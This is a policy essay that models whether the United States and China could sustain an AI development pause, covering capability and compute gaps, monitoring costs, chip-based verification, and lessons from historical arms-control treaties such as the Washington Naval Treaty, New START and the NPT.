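The estimates of the lead in percentages and in months can both be right. DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96 percent on one mathematics test, but on a private test of translating software from one programming language to another, DeepSeek scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. An average that includes many easy tests makes the leader's advantage look small. The harder tests are a better guide to military advantage, because an attacker or a research laboratory needs AI for the tasks that weaker models fail.

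Kimi K3 made the gap look smaller still in July. It beat the newest American models at designing web pages and other user interfaces, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The cyber tests a week later showed that it had not caught up everywhere. The gap may have been widening again by late November, when Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says distillation only partly explains China's progress, so stopping it might not restore a large American lead.

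All of these figures cover released models. Companies also have unreleased models, and nobody outside the companies can say how far apart those are.

The gap in computing power is much wider. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports an October estimate by Epoch AI, which relied mainly on customs records because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging. The United States had acquired 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022, and 78 percent of what was added in the first half of 2026. China had about 18 percent of the chips but only 10 percent of the computing power, because its chips were weaker. Customs records are probably least reliable for chips that China makes and packages itself. For computing capacity in general, rather than AI chips, a Chinese engineer quoted in *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026)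 put the United States' share at 46 percent and China's at 21 percent.

Computing power matters even when models are equally good. A country with seven times as much computing power as a rival can run seven times as many copies of the same model to write software, look for flaws in the rival's networks or do research. Two countries whose models get similar test scores can therefore differ greatly in what they can do with AI.

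Adoption is harder to compare, because office software, factory robots and military systems have no common unit. Li cites a forecast by a Chinese research institute that the country would process 100 quadrillion tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, in 2026. This suggests heavy use, but a token could be used to design an engine or to write an advertisement. Zhou (2026), in *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms*, reports that an American survey found China strong at using AI in the physical world. If that is right, China may lead in some of the uses Ding considers most important, even though the United States leads in frontier models and computing power.

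### Findings that would change the stake

Several uncertainties could each make the positional stake much larger or smaller.

| Uncertainty | Would raise the stake | Would lower the stake |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear forces | AI can track nearly every submarine and mobile missile | Submarines and missiles remain hard to find |
| Cyber operations | Attackers find flaws faster than defenders can repair them | Developers use AI to remove most flaws before release |
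| AI research | AI speeds up its own development many times over | The acceleration soon fades |
| Copying | The leader's models are secure | Rivals match new models within weeks |
| Weapons production | New designs reach armies in months | Factories and training still take years |
| Growth | New technology stays in the country that invented it | It spreads through trade and open models |

Current evidence suggests that countries with secure nuclear forces have a moderate stake in their relative position in AI, and that countries without them have a larger one. The evidence is weakest on the speed of AI research, where a change could matter most. If progress sped up, a gap that stayed at eight months would become a far greater difference in capability but would still look stable in every published ranking.

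Some safety measures would also make a lead in AI more valuable. Better security at American laboratories would keep dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists, but it would make an American lead last longer, which, as Katzke and Futerman warned, would give a rival more reason to attack.

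## Whether rivals can detect cheating in time

A state that keeps an agreement while its rival secretly breaks it falls behind without knowing it. In the coalition model, when the positional stake was large, one undetected cheater left every honest state worse off than if nobody had signed. Rivals will therefore want to know before signing how soon they would discover a breakout and whether they could still respond. A state's response window is the time it has to detect and answer a breakout before losing its position.

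In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) works out how long this window might be if the two leading AI powers agreed to a pause, and how long the agreement could last.

### How long a leader that stops stays ahead

In Gan's model, the follower is six months behind. It advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader, and each month this learning closes a fixed share of the gap. If the leader stops, the follower slows down as it gets closer because it has less left to learn from the leader.

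A simplified version with steady research shows the effect. Suppose the gap is 100 units, the follower's own research covers 3.4 units a month, and learning covers 13.3 percent of whatever gap remains. At first the follower moves at 16.7 units a month, which would close the gap in six months if it continued. When the gap is down to 50, it moves at only 10 units a month, and near the end at little more than 3.4. The first half of the gap takes less than four months and the second half more than eight, so the follower needs 12 months in all. The general formula is

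T = ln(1 + δG/a)/δ,

where G is the gap, a is the speed of the follower's own research and δ is the share of the gap that learning closes each month.

In the full model, research also speeds up as AI improves and computing power grows. Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, then calculated that learning would have to amount to about 81 percent of the follower's initial progress for the two figures to be consistent.

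### What monitoring has to achieve

The two countries agree to stop advancing their AI while they continue safety research. Each can then comply or secretly advance. Surviving is worth 1 to a country, and strategic control is worth another 4, which the two split equally unless one of them breaks out successfully.

| Outcome for one country | Chance of catastrophe | Value if it survives | Cost | Payoff |
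|---|---|---|---|---|
| It breaks out and the rival does not respond | 20% | 5 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both hold back | 10% | 3 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 40% | 3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 20% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. But if a country discovers its rival's breakout in time, it will start racing again, because racing gives it a payoff of 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. The cheater then gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. If the chance of discovery is p, a cheater can expect 3.2 − 2.2p, which is no better than the 2.5 from complying once p reaches 32 percent. This modest chance is enough because a successful breakout gives the cheater only 0.7 more than complying, while a discovered one gives it 1.5 less.

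Gan measures monitoring by m, the average number of times a month that it would reveal a breakout under way. The chance of at least one discovery in w months is 1 − e^(−mw), which reaches 32 percent when mw is 0.383. To reach that chance in a 12-month window, m has to be about 0.032, or one discovery every 31 months on average.

Monitoring costs each country 27m, which comes to 0.86 here. Mutual restraint is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring. The agreement can therefore hold only if

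0.383/w ≤ 1.5/27,

which requires a window of at least 6.9 months. Even then, both countries will race if each expects the other to.

Deterring a breakout is also much easier than making sure it fails. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. To cut that chance to 10 percent, each country would have to spend about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the agreement.

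### Why the window shrinks

Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, even during the pause. The gap in capability stays the same, but a follower that starts cheating later has more chips and so catches up faster.

| Months into the pause | Catch-up time in months | Monitoring needed (m) | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
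| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The agreement stops being sustainable at month 18.9. After two years, the countries would have to spend so much on monitoring that they would rather race, which is worth 1.0 to them. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last until month 31.8, when too little of the planned three-year pause remains for a breakout to succeed. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement cannot start.

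Slow decisions also shorten the agreement. If a government needs two months to restart its programme after discovering a breakout, the agreement lasts only until month 10.9. It ends at the same point if governments respond at once but computing power doubles every three months instead of six.

The window for detecting cheating is shorter between countries that are more alike. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could make up a six-month lag in 4.4 months through its own research alone. That is shorter than the required window of 6.9 months, so no agreement is possible unless monitoring becomes cheaper. Halving the cost of monitoring would reduce the required window to about 3.5 months. If the two countries are also equal in capability, a cheater is ahead immediately, and the agreement depends on how large a lead would be decisive. It cannot start if six months' worth of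 full-speed progress is enough, but it can last about a year if 12 months' worth is needed.

Countries could extend the agreement by committing to equal safety research, which makes mutual restraint safer and therefore more valuable. In Gan's example, this delays the agreement's end from month 18.9 to month 25.5. They could also limit the growth in computing power that causes the problem. If computing power stopped growing, the window in the model would stay at 12 months. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements, only two of which include caps on chip production.

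### How far to trust these dates

The dates depend on payoffs and a monitoring cost that Gan chose for illustration. Gan also assumed that every discovery of cheating is correct, so false alarms never restart the race, and that the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. If that window shrinks as well, the agreement could end at month 12.4.

The six-month lag is reasonable for China. Chan told Congress that the best Chinese models were "several months or more" behind, and CAISI estimated the gap at about eight months. The 12-month catch-up time is more doubtful. It implies that the follower's own research is only as fast as 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power would allow, but Epoch AI estimates that China has about a seventh as much computing power as the United States. Under Gan's formula, a country with a seventh of the leader's computing power would make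 up a six-month lag in about 10 months if it learned nothing from the leader, and sooner if it learned anything.

The result also depends heavily on what a breakout is worth. If an unanswered breakout were worth 5 instead of 3.2 and nothing else changed, the countries would need a window of almost 18 months, and no agreement could start. If Aschenbrenner is right that a lead of months would decide everything, a breakout would be worth a great deal, and this model would give little reason to expect an agreement.

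But a follower's breakout could also be worth much less than Gan assumes. Suppose the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out the full three years. The follower overtakes the leader, but then it has nobody to learn from, and its own research is only 13 percent as fast as the leader's would be. The leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6. So the payoff of 3.2 makes sense only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, perhaps because the follower could use it to attack or threaten the leader.

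A more dangerous race doesn't always strengthen the agreement. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, a race has about an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. At that risk, a leader that caught a rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart would not deter anyone. After about six months of safety research, a race would be safe enough to make the threat believable, and the agreement could then hold until month 10.4. The same group's Plan A, which Gan uses as a test case, calls for the United States and China to pause for five years.

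### What monitors would have to find

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: making sure known data centres obey the rules, tracking new chips, and finding undeclared chips. They think governments could enforce the rules at known data centres, because inspectors could cut off the power as a last resort. New chips are also fairly easy to track, since one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all advanced processors and only three companies make the fast memory they need.

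Undeclared chips are the hardest part of detecting cheating. Epoch AI estimated that the world had 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million to their owners, but it could place only 15 percent of all chips in particular buildings. It used public sources and looked only for large sites, so intelligence agencies could probably do better. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones.

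Whether that is good enough depends on what the agreement bans. If each H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 10,000 of them would take about three days to reach 10^24 operations, the maximum for a training run in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. A site small enough for satellites to miss could therefore break that treaty within a week. Gan's breakout is much larger, because the follower restarts its entire research programme. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s would draw about 130 megawatts. A military reactor could supply that much power away from the public grid, so the paper also suggests relying on spies, leaks and whistleblowers. As algorithms improve and dangerous training needs fewer chips, all these methods will become less reliable.

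### Why states refuse inspections

Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the cost of inspections is usually trivial compared with that of an arms race. They argue that states refuse inspections because those thorough enough to prove compliance can also show a rival how to attack.

Most theories attribute arms races to the fear of secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman ask why states don't remove that fear by letting inspectors go wherever they like. In their model, rivals could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, if inspections revealed only whether a state was arming. With perfect monitoring, a state would learn immediately if its rival broke the deal and would be no worse off than if it had never signed.

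But if inspections also reveal weaknesses, inspectors must see enough to deter cheating, but not so much that their own government would rather attack than keep the agreement. Suppose that inspectors who visit a share x of a country's sensitive sites have a chance x of discovering a breakout. The agreement is worth 2.5 to their government, and what they learn makes an attack worth 1 + 3x. If deterring a breakout takes a 32 percent chance of discovery, as in Gan's example, x must be at least 0.32. An attack is worth more than the agreement only when x is above 0.5, so any share between 0.32 and 0.5 works. If each visit reveals twice as much about the country's weaknesses, an attack is worth 1 + 6x, which exceeds the value of the agreement when x is above 0.25. Any share high enough to deter a breakout would then also make an attack more attractive than the agreement.

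Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three settings whose arms races account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries.

- **Iraq, 1990 to 2003.** Iraq had suspended its programmes for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. The office responsible for hiding the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and the United States was trying to overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact coup plotters. American officials took Iraq's obstruction as evidence that it had weapons to hide, and this contributed to the 2003 invasion.
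- **The great powers between the world wars.** They limited battleships, which took years to build and which spies could easily count. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspections. France insisted on these, but Britain refused, partly because they would have shown how low its military stocks had fallen and led France to doubt that Britain could defend it.
- **The Cold War.** In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to verify a ban on medium-range missiles, then concluded that it could not accept them itself. Negotiators later settled on limited inspections, including a sensor at a missile factory that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. The two sides signed a treaty in 1987.

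In the missile case, the countries and weapons stayed largely the same while the inspections became less revealing, and agreement followed. This is good evidence for the theory, although Soviet leaders also changed their minds about how much inspections would expose. In Iraq, better-designed inspections might not have helped, because inspectors needed access to the offices and palaces that kept Saddam safe.

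Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral inspector could ease the problem by reporting only whether a state was complying. Both sides would have to trust the inspector, which is difficult after what happened in Iraq. In addition to a neutral inspector, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has the United States and China make their own checks and lets any member demand an inspection of a suspicious site. They borrowed the right to demand inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that no state has ever used it there.

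### Telling permitted AI from forbidden AI

How much inspectors need to see depends on the technology. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) studied 24 military technologies and found that two characteristics matter most: how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones, and how widely a country's armed forces and economy use the technology. Outsiders need closer inspections if they can't tell the uses apart. If the technology is widely used, inspectors who come to check one thing will also learn about many others.

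| | Narrow use | Widespread use |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles from 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships: agreements rely on spies or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear materials: states accept thorough inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites from 1970: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone", and the only agreement they found there was the ban on biological weapons, which has serious verification problems. The failed talks on anti-satellite weapons show why agreement is hard. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, so in 1978 the Soviet Union wanted to count the American space shuttle as a weapon. Only inspections could have settled such disputes, and the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspections might reveal too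 much about other American activities in space.

Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall in the dead zone because it is hard to distinguish from civilian AI and likely to be used almost everywhere. They suggest that states limit what they do with AI instead of what they build. But other states could then respond only after the damage is done, which is too late if the fear is that a new system will escape human control.

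A limit on frontier training might avoid part of this problem, because inspectors would only have to measure how much computing power went into a model, not determine what it was for. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the 1930s, when the powers could have banned all motor vehicles instead of trying to tell tanks from tractors. That ban would have been easy to verify but ruinous for the civilian economy. A cap on training would do less damage, because countries could keep using the AI they already had.

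Frontier training also happens at far fewer sites than AI use does. It resembles uranium enrichment in this respect, which inspectors can check without learning much about a country's other forces. The comparison is imperfect because a data centre that trains models may also serve customers, hold trade secrets and be used by an intelligence agency. A limit on frontier training therefore looks easier to verify than a limit on military AI on both of Vaynman and Volpe's measures, but only while such training needs enormous data centres.

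### Checks built into the chips

Hardware-based verification aims to let inspectors check specific facts without giving them wider access. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, by Onni Aarne and James Petrie, describes a small security processor attached to each AI chip inside a tamper-resistant case. The processor could confirm, for example, that a training run stayed below an agreed limit, without revealing the model or the data. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* points out that this could also avoid exposing other secrets, such as a data centre's security measures.

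Countries would still need some inspections to check that nobody had tampered with the devices. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors examine only randomly chosen chips or racks. Each side would also have to trust that the other had not hidden a flaw in the design. Aarne and Petrie propose that rivals either design the device together or each supply a processor for it, with the device locking itself if the two processors disagree.

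Most of the technology for detecting cheating is not ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the tools a treaty would need most, such as meters on chips and proof of how a developer trained a model, still require research. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to gather evidence of how a data centre uses its chips without a processor that both sides trust, but it is not designed to find undeclared chips. Devices can only monitor chips they are attached to, so countries would still need spies and satellites to find the others.

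Even a limit that inspectors could verify perfectly might not make AI safe. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, where experts can check physical measurements against objective standards. Nobody has a comparable test for whether an AI system will cause harm, so a treaty would have to limit something measurable, such as computing power, even though it might not track the danger.

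Preparing verification measures could take years. The International Atomic Energy Agency took thirteen years from its founding to agree on its model for thorough inspections. IFP, an American research group, recommended in 2026 that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to start preparing such measures before the two countries need them.

Countries would also have to decide whether the chips should only report what they do or also block forbidden work. Aarne and Petrie think blocking could give a cheater a larger head start, even though it seems safer. If one country found a way around the locks, its rival's chips would still be locked, and the rival would need time to free them. If the chips only reported, the rival could start racing as soon as it discovered the breach.

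Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to estimate how large a head start an agreement can withstand. Let keeping the agreement be worth 1, winning the race W, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe 0. If a race has a chance p of ending in catastrophe, and the first country to cheat would otherwise win with probability h, neither country gains by cheating as long as

W(1 − p)h < 1.

If W is 1.5 and p is 10 percent, the agreement is stable while h is below 74 percent. If W is 2, h has to be below 56 percent, so countries that care more about winning need to detect cheating faster. Aarne and Petrie expect chips that only report to keep h fairly close to 50 percent. They would prefer locks only if a cheater could win within hours of being discovered, and they consider such a fast win implausible for now.

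A drawback of chips that only report is that both countries would still own large numbers of unrestricted chips. If the agreement collapsed, they could immediately use all of them for the kinds of training it had banned, and the resulting race could be faster and more dangerous than the one they had agreed to stop.

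## Who had to join past arms agreements

If states compete for position, an arms agreement needs every near-peer of its members but can do without weaker states. A century of arms treaties offers a rough test of this prediction. The most useful evidence is which states the members insisted on including and what the treaty said about outsiders. The number of members is weaker evidence, because free riding also produces small agreements. Terms about outsiders are informative because a country that worries about rival navies may well build more ships when an outsider does, while a country that worries only about global warming has no reason to burn more coal when an outsider does.

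| Agreement | States bound by the limits | Notable outsiders | Provision about outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | United States, British Empire, Japan, France, Italy | Germany, Soviet Russia | No oversized warships for outsiders, and no transfers to foreign navies |
| London Naval Treaty, 1930 (Part III) | United States, British Commonwealth, Japan | France, Italy | A member may build more if an outsider's building threatens it |
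| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Most countries | India, Israel, Pakistan | Nuclear exports only under inspection |
| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | United States, Soviet Union | Britain, France, China | General right to withdraw |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | United States, Soviet Union | China | General right to withdraw |
| New START, 2010 | United States, Russia | Britain, France, China | No transfers of strategic weapons, apart from existing arrangements |

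### The naval treaties

The Washington treaty limited capital ships, mainly battleships. According to the official British text, His Majesty's Stationery Office's *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1924), the United States and the British Empire could each have 525,000 tons of them, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The treaty took effect only when all five had ratified it. Any one could later end it for all five by giving two years' notice, though not before the end of 1936. This termination clause matches the coalition model, in which states with a large positional stake abandon restraint when one of them leaves.

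Germany and Soviet Russia stayed outside the treaty, but neither was a near-peer. The peace settlement of 1919 had left Germany with six old battleships, and revolution and civil war had ruined the Russian fleet. The members still made sure that outsiders could not catch up by buying warships from them. They could not build another country a warship larger than the treaty allowed for their own navies, and they could not sell or give their own warships to any foreign navy. An AI treaty could likewise stop members from supplying chips or trained models to non-members.

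Salib's objection to a pacing deal with China is that a state will never agree to a lower rank. Japan's signing of the Washington Naval Treaty is evidence against this, because Japan accepted 60 percent of the American limit. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, the head of Japan's delegation, Katō Tomosaburō, saw an advantage in limits that would also shrink the American fleet. The United States, Britain and Japan also promised not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands, which made an American attack on Japan harder. A state in second or third place may therefore accept a freeze if it expects to fall further behind without one and gets something else for its security. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty, after failing to win equality, and the treaty ended two years later.

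The Washington treaty did not limit the number of smaller warships, so the five powers met again in London in 1930. The treaty they signed there, transcribed by NavWeaps as *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, limited the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines only for the United States, the British Commonwealth and Japan. France would not accept equality with Italy, so both countries joined only the other parts of the treaty.

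Britain could not ignore the French and Italian fleets, so Article 21 let a member raise its own limit if it decided that an outsider's new ships had "materially affected" its security. It first had to tell the other two members by how much and why, and they could then raise their limits in proportion. If Britain had answered new French destroyers by raising its destroyer limit of 150,000 tons by 10 percent, the United States could also have gone from 150,000 to 165,000 tons, and Japan from 105,500 to 116,050.

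This escalator clause let the agreement survive without France and Italy and kept the three members in the same ratio to each other, but it also let an outsider loosen the limits on all three. In an AI agreement, a similar clause could raise the cap on training whenever an outsider trained a larger model. Battleships took years to build, so other navies had time to respond. The clause would work less well for AI if an outsider's lead became dangerous before members could train a model to match it.

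Japan, a major naval power, walked out of the conference that produced the second London naval treaty of 1936. NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, a transcription of that treaty, lists only the United States, France and Britain as parties. The treaty reduced the largest permitted gun from 16 inches to 14, on condition that the other Washington powers agreed. Japan refused, so the limit went back to 16. In 1938 the three members also raised the maximum size of a battleship from 35,000 tons to 45,000 because they suspected Japan of building bigger ones. They had accepted limits in 1922 even though weaker states stayed outside the treaty, but they would not hold back much while a near-equal built freely.

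### The superpowers and China

Starting in the 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their long-range nuclear weapons without Britain, France or China joining. They could do this because their arsenals were so much larger. START I, which they signed in 1991, allowed each of them about 6,000 warheads, so an outsider with 300 had 5 percent as many.

Even so, the Soviet government took account of countries outside the agreement. In 1972, it declared that it would add missile submarines if America's NATO allies built more of them than planned. The United States rejected this claim.

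START I also needed new members before it could take effect. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine were not independent countries when negotiations began, but they became indispensable because they inherited some of the Soviet Union's strategic weapons when it broke up. All three became parties to START I through a 1992 protocol and promised to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons. Russia would not let START I take effect until Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it did in 1994.

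The INF Treaty shows what can happen when a country outside an arms agreement catches up. It banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, while China remained free to build them. In 2007, the United States and Russia jointly asked other countries to accept the same ban, without success. The United States announced its withdrawal in February 2019, and the treaty ended that August.

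The United States said it left the INF Treaty because Russia had tested and deployed a forbidden missile. President Trump had also complained in 2018 that China was building such weapons while the United States could not. It is hard to say how much each reason mattered. Russia's cheating might have ended the treaty even if China had had no missiles. But the United States later sent one of its new intermediate-range launchers to the Philippines, which suggests that competition with China was also a real reason.

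New START, the last treaty in the series, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. China had about 600 warheads in 2025, or 39 percent of that limit. This comparison exaggerates China's position, because the United States and Russia each kept thousands more warheads in storage or as shorter-range weapons. But as those two countries cut their arsenals and China enlarged its once negligible one, China became difficult to leave out of arms agreements.

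New START expired on 5 February 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Trump turned down President Putin's offer to keep respecting the treaty's main limits, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a new kind of arms control that included China. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. By December, no negotiations on new limits had begun.

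China has traditionally refused to take part in nuclear arms control until the United States and Russia make deep cuts. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and announced a dialogue on nuclear risks, but agreed on no steps towards limits. Xi's statement did not repeat China's demand for deep cuts, but by Trump's account, China would want the United States to give up 2,000 weapons before China stopped building more.

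Adding a third power also makes it harder to agree on fair limits. Suppose a treaty allowed each of the three 1,000 warheads. An American government that feared Russia and China might act together would see 2,000 warheads against its 1,000. If the treaty instead gave the United States 2,000 to match the other two combined, Russia and China would each face an American arsenal twice the size of their own. No set of limits lets every state equal the sum of its rivals. Russia raises the same objection about NATO. When it suspended its participation in New START in 2023, Putin said that British and French weapons had to count as well.

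This history supports the idea that near-peers have to join arms agreements, but the war in Ukraine and distrust of Russia also weakened the case for New START. American officials who disliked the treaty could cite China's absence even if they didn't expect China to join.

### Local rivals and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) looks like an exception because nearly every country has joined, although most could never have built a bomb. *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* (Verdier, 2008) explains its membership by treating the spread of nuclear weapons as many separate prisoner's dilemmas. Brazil, for example, worried far more about an Argentine bomb than about a North Korean one.

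In Verdier's model, each country has one rival. A weapons programme costs c, and a country that arms alone takes z from its rival, so z works like the positional stake. A country therefore gets z − c if it arms alone, 0 if neither arms, −c if both arm and −z if only its rival arms. This is a prisoner's dilemma when z is larger than c.

The nuclear powers, acting together, want both countries to abstain. They offer a reward a for joining and complying, threaten a penalty d for staying out, and threaten a penalty s for cheating. A cheat escapes detection, and keeps the reward, with probability q. To make a country join and comply, they need

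a = z − c − d

and

s = q(z − c)/(1 − q) + d.

If z is 5, c is 2 and d is 1, the reward must be 2. The penalty for cheating must be 4 if half of all cheats escape, and 10 if three-quarters do. A more intense rivalry raises both the reward and the cheating penalty needed. A larger penalty for staying out reduces the reward needed but increases the cheating penalty needed, because it pushes more reluctant countries into the treaty.

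A single treaty takes little effort to negotiate, but it has to offer every member the same reward. Separate deals can give each country only the reward it requires, but each one takes effort to arrange. Take a simplified case in which the nuclear powers use only rewards. Ten countries would abstain in return for rewards of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. Each country's abstention is worth 10 to the nuclear powers, and each separate deal costs 2.5 to arrange. A treaty that gives 3 to each of the first three countries costs 9 in rewards. Adding the fourth would mean giving 4 to all four, which raises the total by 7 to 16. A separate deal with the fourth costs only 6.5, so the nuclear powers make separate deals with it and with the fifth, sixth and seventh. A deal with the eighth would cost 10.5, more than its abstention is worth to them, so they leave out the last three countries.

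Verdier finds the same three groups in practice:

- Countries with low costs joined on the treaty's terms. Sweden could have built a bomb, but its prime minister told the United States in 1963 that its decision would depend on whether West Germany got one.
- Countries with intermediate costs needed something more. When South Korea tried to buy a plant that could have supplied plutonium for a bomb, the United States threatened to stop supplying a reactor and promised to keep its troops in the country.
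- Countries with high costs stayed out. India, Israel and Pakistan never signed, and North Korea signed but later withdrew.

Verdier then tested whether rivalry had delayed ratification, using a Cox model, which estimates how a characteristic changes the rate at which countries that have not yet ratified do so. The main version covered 157 countries, 151 of which ratified during the period. Countries in a lasting rivalry ratified at a rate 41 percent lower than similar countries without one. A defence guarantee from a superpower raised the rate by 71 percent. On these estimates, a country with both a lasting rivalry and a superpower guarantee ratified at about the same rate as a country with neither (0.59 × 1.71 ≈ 1.01).

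Richer and more populous countries, which could more easily afford a bomb, were slower to join. Countries ratified somewhat faster once their neighbours had, although the evidence for this is weaker. The total number of members had no noticeable effect in the main analysis. Governments deciding whether to give up a weapon therefore seem to have cared more about whether a nearby rival had signed than about how many other countries had.

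The treaty also grew more slowly when the nuclear powers could not enforce it. Between 1977 and 1991, the countries that supplied nuclear technology disagreed about exports, and inspections were weak. Countries ratified the treaty at about half the rate they did before and after that period. Brazil and Argentina, which had not joined, started weapons programmes, and Libya, Iran, Iraq and North Korea, which had, began to cheat. An AI treaty that relied on the few suppliers of advanced chips could weaken in the same way if one of them started selling freely.

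These results need some caution. In the first version of the test, neither rivalry nor guarantees had a clear effect. The effects appeared after Verdier allowed for the Rio Pact, a defence agreement between the United States and Latin American countries, whose members were unusually slow to ratify. Verdier has no firm explanation for the exception. Superpowers may also have given guarantees mainly to governments that already trusted them and were likely to ratify anyway. Ratification also doesn't ensure compliance, since the four cheats broke the promise they made by ratifying.

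Verdier's result is consistent with the coalition model, in which a large positional stake can bring every rival in, because that model assumes that a state that stays out causes the others to give up restraint. Pakistan's refusal to sign the NPT will not lead Sweden to build a bomb, so it does not endanger the whole treaty. The NPT also allows India's rival China to keep its weapons as one of the five recognised nuclear powers, so India would lock in a position below China by joining. Pakistan would lock in a position below India if it joined alone.

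An AI treaty could use Verdier's combination of rewards, separate deals and penalties to keep more states from reaching the frontier. The United States might offer its allies protection and access to its models, as it offered them nuclear protection. It is less clear who could restrain the United States and China themselves. The superpowers could reward or pressure South Korea, but no stronger state exists to do the same to the United States and China.

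### Technology in return for restraint

The NPT also offered civilian nuclear technology. By the end of 1966, the American and Soviet governments had agreed to stop weapons technology from spreading, but other countries objected to a permanent division between states with nuclear weapons and states without. Article IV of the treaty therefore promised "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge for peaceful uses.

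Stafford and Trager (2022) ask in *The IAEA Solution* whether a similar exchange could prevent a dangerous AI race. In their model, a leader and a laggard can each fund research in every period. A discovery brings immediate benefits, but research sometimes causes an accident that hurts both states. At some unknown point, a discovery produces transformative AI. The first state to reach it gains from then on, and the other loses.

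Under the proposed deal, the laggard stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a new discovery, it shares an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either breaks the deal, they race. The laggard gets useful technology without paying for research, the leader is sure to reach transformative AI first, and both face fewer accidents because only one is experimenting.

If ordinary AI discoveries are not very valuable, a large enough gap prevents a race, because a laggard that far behind either takes the deal or gives up without one. If they are more valuable, even a distant laggard wants to keep researching. To prevent a race, the gap may then have to be neither too small nor too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a laggard one discovery behind prefers to race because it might win. When the gap is two discoveries, both sides accept the deal. When it is three or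 more, the leader is so likely to win that it would rather keep its technology to itself.

In that example, losing the race lowers the laggard's payoff by 4 in every later period. If the reduction is only 1, the two sides reach no deal, whatever the gap between them. The laggard would always accept one, but it is a less determined opponent, so the leader doesn't think a race is worth preventing. Higher stakes can thus help this kind of agreement, although in most of the other models they make a race harder to stop.

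Paying a laggard not to race sometimes works less well than sharing technology with it. Suppose that a race would cost the leader 10 this year, and 2 less each year as the paid laggard falls further behind. The leader would pay 5 a year for three years, but in the fourth year a race would cost it only 4, so it would stop paying. A laggard that foresaw this would start racing earlier, while it still had a chance, and the leader would then have no reason to pay at all. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough for its threat to race to remain credible. Stafford and Trager also find that some deals can survive when the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing secret research, if transformative AI is far away or accidents are costly.

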